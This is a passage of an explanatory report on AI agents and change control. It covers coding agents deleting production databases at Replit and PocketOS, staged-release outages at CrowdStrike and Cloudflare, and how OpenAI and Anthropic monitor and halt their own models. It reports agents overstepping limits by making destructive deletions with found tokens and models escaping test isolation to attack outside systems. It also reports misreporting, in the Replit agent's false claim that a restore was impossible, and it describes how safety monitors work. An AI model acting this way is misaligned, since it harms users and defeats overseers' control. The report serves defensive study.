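The agent told Lemkin that it could not restore the database, but Replit had backups, and its rollback feature worked when he tried it anyway. The false answer could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on the data or started to rebuild it by hand. After an incident like this, someone should check the backups directly rather than ask the agent that caused it.

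Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He also promised a mode that would let users plan changes with the agent without letting it make any. The separation matters more because it protects users who forget to select that mode.

### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 an agent deleted its production database in nine seconds. The next day, its founder described what happened (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

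The agent was part of Cursor, an AI code editor, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. The volume held the live database, and the agent deleted it using a Railway token it had found in a file unrelated to the task.

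Crane writes that he created the token to add and remove web domains and had no idea it could delete anything. He concludes that every Railway token has full power. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that the token had account-wide access, the broadest kind available. Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and could limit a project token to one environment.

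Crane describes what he made the token for and Abdelwahab describes what it could do, so their accounts conflict only on whether PocketOS could have created a weaker one. Railway's list of token types is specific, so Crane was probably wrong that he couldn't have limited the token to one environment. But he has a point about limiting what a token can do, because apart from permissions for outside applications, the listed types limit only where a token works. A token for managing the live website's domains has to work in production, where it could presumably still have deleted the database.

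Abdelwahab accepts part of the blame. He writes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option created a token with more access than the work required.

Railway also kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The most recent copy that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

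More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Abdelwahab says PocketOS did get all its data back. He explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site whether or not customers set up their own, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. He does not specify which copy Railway used. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane also said the data had been restored. The lasting harm was therefore the disruption to PocketOS and its customers, who had no way of knowing that weekend that another copy existed.

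In July 2026 a Russian news site reported that an agent running on Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the backups saved only part of the data.

### Why an instruction is not an access limit

PocketOS and Cursor had both given the agent written safety rules. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

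This "confession" is no better than Grok's story about a rogue employee as evidence of why the agent acted as it did. The rules are better evidence because Crane confirms that they match Cursor's documented instructions and those of his own project.

One of the rules the agent quoted prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that records the history of a project's code, so the rule's wording did not cover deleting a disk at a hosting company. Most engineers would understand that someone who forbids the smaller harm also forbids the larger one. A model usually generalises the rule in the same way, but it is not guaranteed to.

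Instructions to a coding agent are part of the text the model reads, so they make some actions less likely but can't block them. A separate system, such as the database, enforces access limits. If the agent tries to delete a table, the database checks the permissions of the agent's account and rejects the request if they don't include deletion. This works the same way whether the agent misread the rule, forgot it in a long session or followed instructions a stranger had put in text it read.

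Instructions also have to work every time. Suppose the invented shop's agents meet 5,000 situations a year in which deleting something looks like a quick fix, and they follow the rule against it 99.9% of the time. The shop should still expect about five forbidden deletions a year.

Tests of an agent's behaviour have the same limitation. Crane quotes the first reaction of Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper: "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Evals, which are tests of how an AI system behaves, can show that a mistake is rare in the situations the testers thought of, but they don't remove the permissions that make it possible. Railway's evals may not have covered this agent, because Cursor is another company's product.

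Crane describes system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing", but they are still worth writing. An agent that has to change a database's structure needs powerful permissions, and clear instructions will prevent many mistakes that those permissions allow.

### Separate identities and read-only access

If the shop's agent has its own account, "refund-agent", the shop can give that account less access than the engineer has. The logs then show which actions were the agent's and which were hers, and an administrator can block the agent without blocking her. The Financial Times reported that AWS gave Kiro an engineer's permissions. If so, Kiro had no such separation.

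Railway now recommends that AI tools connect through a service made for them. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the tool may reach. The tool gets a short-lived token, so no token has to be stored in a file. Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that, because this service offers only predefined tools, an agent can't "go rogue". The agent at PocketOS reached Railway through a token that someone had left on the computer for another purpose, and a safer connection would not have removed that token. The agent also has to run somewhere it can't read the engineer's other credentials, such as a container that holds only the project it is working on.

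Most of an agent's work on a bug is reading, so its account can be read-only until it needs to change something. Setting this limit in the database is safer than setting it in the agent's own software. Cursor's Plan Mode, for example, is supposed to restrict an agent to reading until the user approves its plan. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands anyway. A Cursor employee then acknowledged a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits. With a read-only database account, an agent affected by such a bug could not have deleted records, though it could still have exposed them.

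### Approval for deletions, and backups out of reach

Kiro asks before every action by default, so an engineer who has approved a hundred harmless commands is likely to approve the next one without reading it, as tired reviewers do with code changes. Engineers are more likely to notice the question if the agent asks only before destructive actions. Railway takes this approach with its own agent, which must leave destructive operations for the user to review before they take effect.

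Crane complains that Railway did not require anyone to type "DELETE" before deleting the volume. That step would slow down a person, but an agent can easily type the word. He also demands a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, which is better. A message to the engineer's phone would work, provided that the agent can't read or answer it. For a production database, the message could go to a colleague instead.

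Someone also has to decide which actions are destructive, and the list is never complete. Some toolmakers avoid the question by removing the dangerous command. Prisma, which makes software for working with databases, removed its reset command after agents had used commands of this kind to wipe live data (Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). This prevents one easy accident, but an agent whose account has full control of the database could still delete the data in other ways, so the company using the agent has to limit the account too.

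Backups need protection from an agent's credentials as much as from disk failures. If the same permission can delete both the data and its backups, one mistake can destroy both. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but agents were most likely to use programmatic requests, which took effect at once. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to those requests and to the backups themselves.

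A delay gives a company two days to notice a mistaken deletion, and the loss of a production database is hard to miss. The service may still be down until somebody restores the database. A delay helps less with slow errors, such as an agent overwriting a few customer records every night, so the company also needs older backups.

### Do AI tools cause more incidents?

According to The Decoder, Amazon said after the Cost Explorer outage that it had seen nothing to suggest engineers make more errors when they use AI tools. Few companies are in a better position to know, but Amazon published no comparison, and its statement does not show that it had looked for a difference. The phrase deleted from the March document suggests that at least one person at the company had reached a different view.

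Amazon's statement could also be true even if AI tools lead to more outages, because the tools let engineers make more changes. Suppose the shop used to deploy 1,000 changes a month and 1% of them, or 10, caused an incident. With agents it deploys 1,800 changes a month, and 0.8% cause an incident. Each change is safer, but the shop now has about 14 incidents a month. Whether that is worse overall depends on the value of the extra 800 changes.

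Collections of incidents can't settle the question. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without an attacker, which shows that the problem is not confined to a few famous companies. Like the CERT study of saboteurs, it gives no rate. Cyera also sells products for controlling AI agents. News coverage is selective too. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within a week, which an engineer's ordinary mistake rarely gets. But people make the same mistake. In 2017 an engineer at the code-hosting company GitLab deleted data from the wrong server while trying to fix a problem, and the company lost about six hours of production data.

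It is often unclear which incidents to count as AI incidents. Amazon says the cause of its one AI-related outage in March was "unrelated to AI", although an engineer had acted on an AI tool's bad advice. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes the week of that outage as a reminder that even large organisations can stumble when they deploy AI. Researchers working from the same facts could count either one AI incident that week or none.

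Unlike lists of disasters, surveys cover successful work as well as failures. The best known come from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software professionals every year. In 2024 it estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, a measure based on how often changes fail or need rework. Its 2025 survey again found that teams with more AI use had less stable releases, although they now also delivered software faster.

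This is some evidence for the claim, but it isn't strong. The respondents estimated both their own use of AI and their team's failures, and people who distrust the tools may remember the failures better. Teams under pressure to deliver may adopt AI sooner and also break things more often for other reasons. Such a survey also groups a failed release that took five minutes to reverse with the loss of a database, so it can't show whether agents make rare, severe accidents more likely. Those accidents depend heavily on permissions, which vary between companies.

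A company could get a better answer from its own records by marking every change an agent made and comparing incidents per change between agents and people, on the same systems and for similar work. Agents need their own identities for this, because otherwise everything an agent does appears in the logs under the engineer who started it.

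## Releasing changes in stages: the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages

Staged deployment limits how many machines a bad change can reach, whether a person or a coding agent made it. Its best-documented failures are accidents, and in most of them a company skipped the stages for one kind of change or went through them too quickly to notice a fault.

### How the stages work

Slack, the workplace messaging company, has described a typical staged release. A new version goes first to servers that Slack's own employees use, then to a "canary" group of servers that handles about 2% of customer traffic. If monitoring charts stay steady and no alerts are outstanding, the release widens to 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100%.

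At each stage, the company needs health measurements, such as the share of requests that fail, and a waiting period long enough for problems to appear. It also needs the previous version ready to restore. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, has each team specify in advance what counts as success, how the release will widen and what happens if it fails. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan it published after two outages, explains that new software goes to employees first, then to rising percentages of customers, starting with those on free accounts. If a measurement shows a problem, the system can restore the old version automatically. Some teams set strict thresholds and accept that these will sometimes halt a good release.

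In guidance on its Defender security product, Microsoft suggests that customers update lower-value machines before higher-value ones. This limits the loss from a faulty update, but the lower-value machines may not be typical of the rest. If only the payroll servers run a certain program, a conflict between the update and that program won't appear until the update reaches those servers. It is safer to include at least one machine of each kind in an early stage.

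Suppose a company has one million machines and updates them in stages of 1%, 10% and 100%, waiting 24 hours after each of the first two stages.

| Time from installation until the fault shows | Machines with the change by then |
|---|---|
| Less than 24 hours | 10,000 |
| 30 hours | 100,000 |
| More than 48 hours | 1,000,000 |

In the 30-hour case, the company may still save 90,000 of the 100,000 machines by restoring the old version at once, because those machines got the change a day later and haven't shown the fault yet. This doesn't work if the fault appears on every machine on the same date.

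A fault also has to stand out from ordinary crashes. If one machine in 1,000 crashes on a normal day, the first 10,000 machines to receive a change will have about 10 crashes even without a fault. A fault that crashes one more machine in every 2,000 raises this to about 15, which could be chance. Among 100,000 machines, the same fault raises crashes from about 100 to 150, which is much less likely to be chance.

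### CrowdStrike sends a file to every customer

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that companies install on their computers. Part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, so an error there can crash the machine. Between releases of the program itself, CrowdStrike sends out small files that describe suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) stresses that these files are configuration data, not code.

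On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a new version of one such file, Channel File 291, without staging it. The rules in the file could refer to 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20. A new rule was the first to check the 21st value, so Falcon tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows devices. CrowdStrike's analysis doesn't give a count of failed machines, only that by 29 July the number of its Windows installations online was back to about 99% of its level in the week before the update. Computers running Linux or macOS were not affected because they don't use that file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

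The file had passed several checks. When CrowdStrike tested the feature before its release in February 2024, the test rules accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon never had to read that value, the step that later failed. The first rules sent to customers did the same and caused no problems. An automatic validator checked the July file, but it was built on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company released the file on the basis of testing from March, which had not exercised that step either.

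A staged release would have caught the fault even if nobody knew where to look for it. A machine with the new file crashed the next time Windows notified Falcon of a certain kind of event, so the first group would probably have started failing within minutes. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Restoring the old file centrally would not have fixed all of them, because a machine that crashes while starting up may be unable to download anything. Microsoft had to publish instructions for repairing machines by hand.

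CrowdStrike has since added the missing stages. A new rule must pass a canary test, then goes to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each. The company withdraws the rule if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where they receive these files. Falcon now checks the length of the list before reading from it, which alone would have prevented this crash, but the stages are meant for faults that nobody has anticipated.

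Microsoft also now requires security companies in its programme for antivirus makers to release updates gradually and monitor the results, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (Microsoft, 2025).

### Cloudflare: code in stages, settings in seconds

Cloudflare was already releasing software in stages when it had two large outages in late 2025. But it sent out settings through a different system, which could reach 90% of its servers within seconds.

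One Cloudflare product estimates whether a website visitor is a person or a bot, using a file that lists features of web traffic that help tell them apart. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and, at the time of the first outage, sent it to the whole network at once. On 18 November, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 features, but the faulty version exceeded the servers' limit of 200. The software that handles customers' traffic then failed, and visitors to their websites got error pages. Cloudflare took about three hours to get most traffic flowing again and called the outage its worst since 2019.

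Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Every five minutes, the new file came from either an updated or an old part of the database, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Updating a database in stages offers little protection if a file from any part of it can reach all the servers.

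According to Cloudflare's timeline, an automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first customer errors. If Cloudflare had sent each new file to 1% of its servers for ten minutes before going to the rest, a similar test would probably have stopped the bad file at that stage. Instead, engineers took almost three hours to stop the bad files from spreading.

The second outage began with an urgent security fix. Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 5 December it was protecting customers against a critical vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Its firewall had to examine larger requests, and engineers were releasing that change in stages. They noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Since the tool didn't affect customers' traffic, they turned it off through the global settings system.

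Turning it off triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years in an older version of Cloudflare's traffic software. The change reached the whole network within about a minute and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Automatic alerts came three minutes after the change, and the outage lasted 25 minutes.

Cloudflare released the change that looked risky in stages, but not the one that looked harmless. The November file and CrowdStrike's file had also looked harmless. If engineers can skip staging for any change that seems safe, staging mainly protects against faults they already suspect.

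After the November outage, Cloudflare began work on releasing changes to its settings in stages. It believes this would have helped in the December outage, but the work wasn't finished by then.

### The repairs cause another outage

In February 2026, a change made as part of this work itself caused an outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how engineers automated the risky manual job of removing internet address ranges that customers had brought to Cloudflare and no longer wanted there. Because of a mistake in a query, the program treated all 4,306 ranges as ready for removal. It withdrew them gradually and had removed about 1,100 when an engineer stopped it, 50 minutes after it began.

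At that rate, the program would have needed a little over three hours to withdraw all the ranges. Because it worked slowly, about three-quarters of them were not withdrawn, but it had no automatic halt, so the withdrawals continued until people found the cause. Tuber and Trumic say Cloudflare will add a check that stops such a process when it makes changes too fast or too broadly.

By May 2026 Cloudflare had finished the main work. A progress report on Cloudflare's *Code Orange* says that "in most cases" internal settings now go out in stages, through a new system that monitors each release and can reverse it automatically. The company doesn't list the exceptions. A server that receives a file it can't read now keeps using the previous one. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. That is plausible,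 since the fault showed within minutes, but it remains a projection.

### Faults that appear after the last stage

Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which delivers websites and applications through more than 200 sites worldwide, did release its customers' settings in stages. Each stage had a health check, but the whole sequence took only five to ten minutes. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that incompatible settings passed every check on 29 October 2025 because the crash came from a clean-up task that ran later. By the time it ran, the settings had reached every site, and the system had saved them as the "last known good" version, which it was supposed to restore after a failure. According to InfoQ (2025), the disruption lasted nearly nine hours and affected Microsoft 365 and Xbox Live.

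Earlier that month, the same system had correctly blocked a different set of faulty settings. Engineers then bypassed the block during a manual clean-up, and customers in Europe and Africa lost service. Tiwari and colleagues say Microsoft has since made clean-up work go through the same stages as all other changes.

A fault at Google took much longer to appear. According to Google's report on the June 2025 outage of its cloud services, quoted in Willison (2025), Google released new code region by region from 29 May. The faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, so the staged release did not test it. Nobody made such a change until 12 June, when Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) describes the release as "staging land mines across regions".

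A health check can also measure the wrong thing. During an Azure update on 30 September 2026, the system marked network gateways as healthy before they had reloaded their settings. It therefore updated the backup gateways while the first ones still weren't working, and some customers lost their connections, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). The update was supposed to be gradual, but a temporary pause had just expired, and many waiting updates resumed at once.

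### The cost in speed

After the October outages, Microsoft increased the time it takes to release customers' settings from 5–10 minutes to about 45. Tiwari and colleagues hoped to shorten this again with the Food Taster, an isolated process on every server that loads new settings before the processes serving customers do. A quick crash in the taster does no harm, but to catch a slower fault, the taster would have to run until the fault appeared.

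A 45-minute delay is an annoyance for someone changing a website, but a delayed security fix leaves machines open to attack. In the million-machine example, the average machine gets the fix about 45 hours after the release begins if the two waits are 24 hours each, and about 19 minutes after it begins if they are ten minutes each.

The CrowdStrike fault and both Cloudflare faults would probably have appeared within ten minutes, so very short stages would still give much of the protection of longer ones, though they would miss slower faults. It therefore seems reasonable to shorten the waits between stages when attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, but rarely to skip the first stage. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are often useful but "rarely necessary". In December, Cloudflare released even the urgent fix gradually, and it gives no reason why the testing tool had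 to be turned off everywhere within seconds.

Frequent updates complicate staged releases. Cloudflare produced a new version of its bot file every five minutes, so if each stage lasted ten minutes, several versions would be rolling out at once. Overlapping releases are manageable with enough automation. In one week of 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of the software that runs its customers' programs, and these often overlapped.

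A company with ten servers can stage a change with almost no extra engineering by updating one server, waiting half an hour and then updating the rest. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, argues that staging every setting is a lot of work and doesn't make sense for smaller companies because it slows product development. That is fair about a system like Cloudflare's, but not about this simpler method.

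AI tools may make releasing changes in stages more worthwhile. *Trust But Canary* (2026), a podcast episode about how Meta releases settings, starts from the idea that faster development with AI increases the need for safeguards. Meta also uses AI to reduce unhelpful alerts and to more quickly find which change caused a problem.

### How often staging stops a bad release

There seem to be no public figures for the share of bad releases that staging stops. Slack's *Deploy Safety* has the closest data. Slack found that its own changes had triggered 73% of the incidents that affected customers, and in mid-2023 it began a programme to reduce the harm from those changes. It aimed to detect a bad release before it reached 10% of its servers and to reverse it automatically within ten minutes. By January 2025 the hours of customer impact from such incidents had fallen 90% from their peak, with a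 sharp drop after Slack introduced automatic rollback in April 2024.

The timing suggests that automatic rollback helped, but the 90% fall probably exaggerates its effect. Slack measured the fall from its worst quarter, and the next few quarters would probably have been better anyway. Slack was also running many other projects, and it chose which medium-severity incidents to include. The measure combines the number of bad releases with how long each one hurt customers, so it can't show how many bad releases the early stages caught.

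A company could answer the question by counting how many releases it halted at each stage, how many of those were harmless, and how many bad ones got through. Cloudflare doesn't say how many of its 50 releases it had to reverse. Public incident reports are a poor substitute for these counts, because a company has little reason to publish one about a release that failed on 1% of its machines and was halted there.

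### Staging against deliberate harm

Staging limits the damage from sabotage in the same way, provided the effects appear early. If an insider's change crashes every machine that receives it, the company in the example loses 10,000 machines instead of a million. But restoring the old version repairs only the software. If the change deleted customers' records or sent them to a stranger, the customers in the first stage have already been harmed. This is another reason to start with machines that hold little valuable data.

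Code that causes harm only after a delay can pass through every stage of a release, as the Google fault did by accident. Sabotage code set to run when an employee leaves may stay inactive for months, far longer than any company could wait between stages.

Some harmful changes don't affect the health measurements. Adding a backdoor that nobody has used yet, or changing the refund limit to 7,500 dollars, causes no crashes and doesn't affect error rates. The hypothetical shop could also track its average refund, but it would have to think of this beforehand, and the average would change only when someone used the new limit.

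An insider may also be able to use any route that skips the stages. After the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages, it is sensible to send settings through the same stages as code and to treat a fast route for urgent fixes as an emergency override. The thresholds used to determine whether a release continues also need protection. If each team sets its own, as at Cloudflare, a second person should approve any change to them.

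The halt that Cloudflare planned after February may be more useful against insiders than most health checks, because it is triggered by the action itself rather than by harm to customers. A limit of 50 withdrawals without further approval would have stopped the faulty program after about two minutes. The same limit would stop an angry administrator or a malfunctioning coding agent after 50 withdrawals, provided that neither could raise it alone.

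## How AI companies control changes made by their own models

Hard limits on what an agent can do matter especially at AI companies, because their own models now do much of the engineering. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. At OpenAI, 98% of employees use the company's Codex agents, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*. Both figures come from the companies themselves.

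A model in this position has some of the traits that make an insider dangerous, because it works inside the company's systems, often with an employee's permissions, and can read the code it changes. Unlike Davis Lu, who was one person, a model can repeat the same fault in judgement across thousands of sessions on the same day.

### Who approves the code

Anthropic's engineers choose the work, review Claude's changes and decide what to merge, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). Anthropic also says each engineer now ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. If each line still took as long to review, an engineer who used to spend 40 minutes a day on reviews would now need more than five hours.

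Anthropic calls code review a growing bottleneck and now uses Claude to review code that Claude wrote. GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development* mentions an internal analysis which found that automated review could have prevented roughly a third of the bugs examined. That would be a useful reduction, but the figure is the company's own retrospective estimate and covers bugs rather than sabotage.

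At OpenAI, every proposed change has to pass an AI security scan, and flagged changes can't be merged. Tibo Sottiaux, who heads Codex, described this rule on a podcast, 龙 reports in *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*. He considers the company's review models better than humans at finding bugs and security problems, though the best model in a large 2026 test missed more than a quarter of known bugs. Outsiders also can't tell from the scan requirement whether a second person has to approve each change.

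Sottiaux expects AI to take over checks for correctness and security, leaving people to discuss what a change is for and whether it is worth making. He thinks this discussion doesn't have to happen in the code review. That may be a sensible use of people's time where ordinary quality is concerned, but it creates a security risk, because two engineers at the invented shop could agree to raise the refund limit to 75 dollars without either of them seeing that the code sets it to 7,500.

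Some companies no longer require a person to approve every change. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes how Meta automatically merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its maintainers. OpenAI and Anthropic describe similar systems in which people still review risky changes.

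An AI reviewer is not a trusted person under SLSA's rule, so a change that goes through such a system has at most one trusted person behind it. This makes the accuracy of the risk score important. The changes that caused the worst outages at Cloudflare and CrowdStrike had looked harmless, and a risk score could also rate a dangerous change as harmless. A company should therefore protect the scoring rules as carefully as the rule that requires a reviewer, by having a second person approve any change to them.

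Anthropic's clearest public commitment to two-party approval covers access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic listed this control when it introduced stricter security measures in May 2025. It makes it harder for one employee to steal a model, but it doesn't require anyone to read the code that the model writes. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that Anthropic's current policy requires its security to cover insider threats, and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

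In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says its safeguards include monitoring of proposed code changes and automatic monitoring of how staff use Claude Code, its coding agent. It describes the Claude Code monitoring as "offline", which presumably means that it examines sessions afterwards. Such monitoring is a detective control, so it can lead someone to reverse a harmful change, but it doesn't stop an agent from deleting a database during a session.

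### OpenAI widens a model's access in stages

OpenAI's main gates apply to its models, not to individual code changes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

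| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees' real work, with access to the internet, Slack, source code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Customers' work | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI relies mostly on isolation during research because it does not think alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) can yet prevent harm on its own.

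The second stage matters most for code changes. OpenAI describes the move to staff use as a large change in risk because the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company uses to develop and run its software. Before that move, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past Codex work to see how the new model behaves. Employees who use Codex are normally required to turn on Auto-Review, which evaluates potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user. The engineer who started the agent therefore makes the decision, as in the Cost Explorer outage at AWS.

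The gate also relies more on human judgment than Google's check on each program, where a computer can verify a signature. People have to decide whether a model is safe enough to use OpenAI's source code. An internal safety group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI says it may stop training or hold back a release.

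OpenAI wants to base such decisions on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, as used in aviation and nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, it argued that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model improves by trial and feedback, continues. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

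### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains why the company temporarily withdrew its staff's access to a model trained to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, but the experiment's public instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the public instructions, got past the restrictions on outside access and proposed a change to a public project. OpenAI quickly closed the proposal, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions.

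Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of a model's actions, because steps that seem acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the session continue after reviewing what happened.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity, but it published no detection rate. In one case the monitor missed, the model explored other machines belonging to its user, then tried to enter other employees' machines, but the access limit stopped it. In another, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on one machine, but the command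 timed out.

An agent with its own identity does not have to inherit access to all of its user's machines. OpenAI lists agent identity, isolation and automated review among its controls on agents that run continuously.

### From a 30-minute rule to a 35-second halt

OpenAI tightened its controls after a more serious incident in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards for the test, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

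OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's first changes. OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable services that many systems shared, and reduced standing privileges, the permissions an account keeps even when it doesn't need them. It redesigned its networks so that breaking into one program should not be enough to reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

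Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest. Afterwards it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That is a lot of computing power, and a company under pressure to train faster might be tempted to monitor less.

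Under the August rules, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞. Either the alarm did not fall under the 30-minute rule, or people did not follow the rule. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

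OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection. The monitoring system automatically stops the job if it detects that a model has reached the internet. A similar automatic stop in September could have cut the model's time online from hours to about 15 minutes.

For other emergencies, OpenAI has built a central system called Control Room, which stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The halt happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to give a program a stop function. The delay comes from cached permissions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research models stop producing output, which is safer but could also halt legitimate research.

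A fast halt is useful only once someone or something orders it. In September the slow part was the decision.

OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Models would then write some of the code that monitors and restricts them. Those changes need the strictest human review, for the same reason that engineers shouldn't be able to edit the rule that requires review of their own code.

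### Anthropic's open connection to the internet

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the Python registry, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. An unreleased research model attacked other outside systems. The test instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. One partner had built all the tests, and Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

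At PocketOS, written instructions were used in place of an access limit, while in this case the instructions described a limit that did not exist. Blocking outgoing connections would have kept the attacks inside the test, whatever Claude believed.

It isn't clear that knowing the systems were real would have stopped the models. When Anthropic edited the record of one session to make this more obvious, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It points out that the models kept to the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic is assessing its own product, but it published the session so that others could examine it.

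Anthropic then built a classifier to detect when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task is stricter than OpenAI's Auto-Review, which returns the decision to the user. Anthropic also searched recent internal tests for escapes. It found none among tests run with its own isolation tools, but it found several configuration errors that models had used without compromising any outside system.

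### What outside reviewers can see

Outside reviews of AI companies differ in strength much as audit methods do, from asking staff up to performing a control again.

Much of the published work is document review. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and other materials, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. METR found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places.

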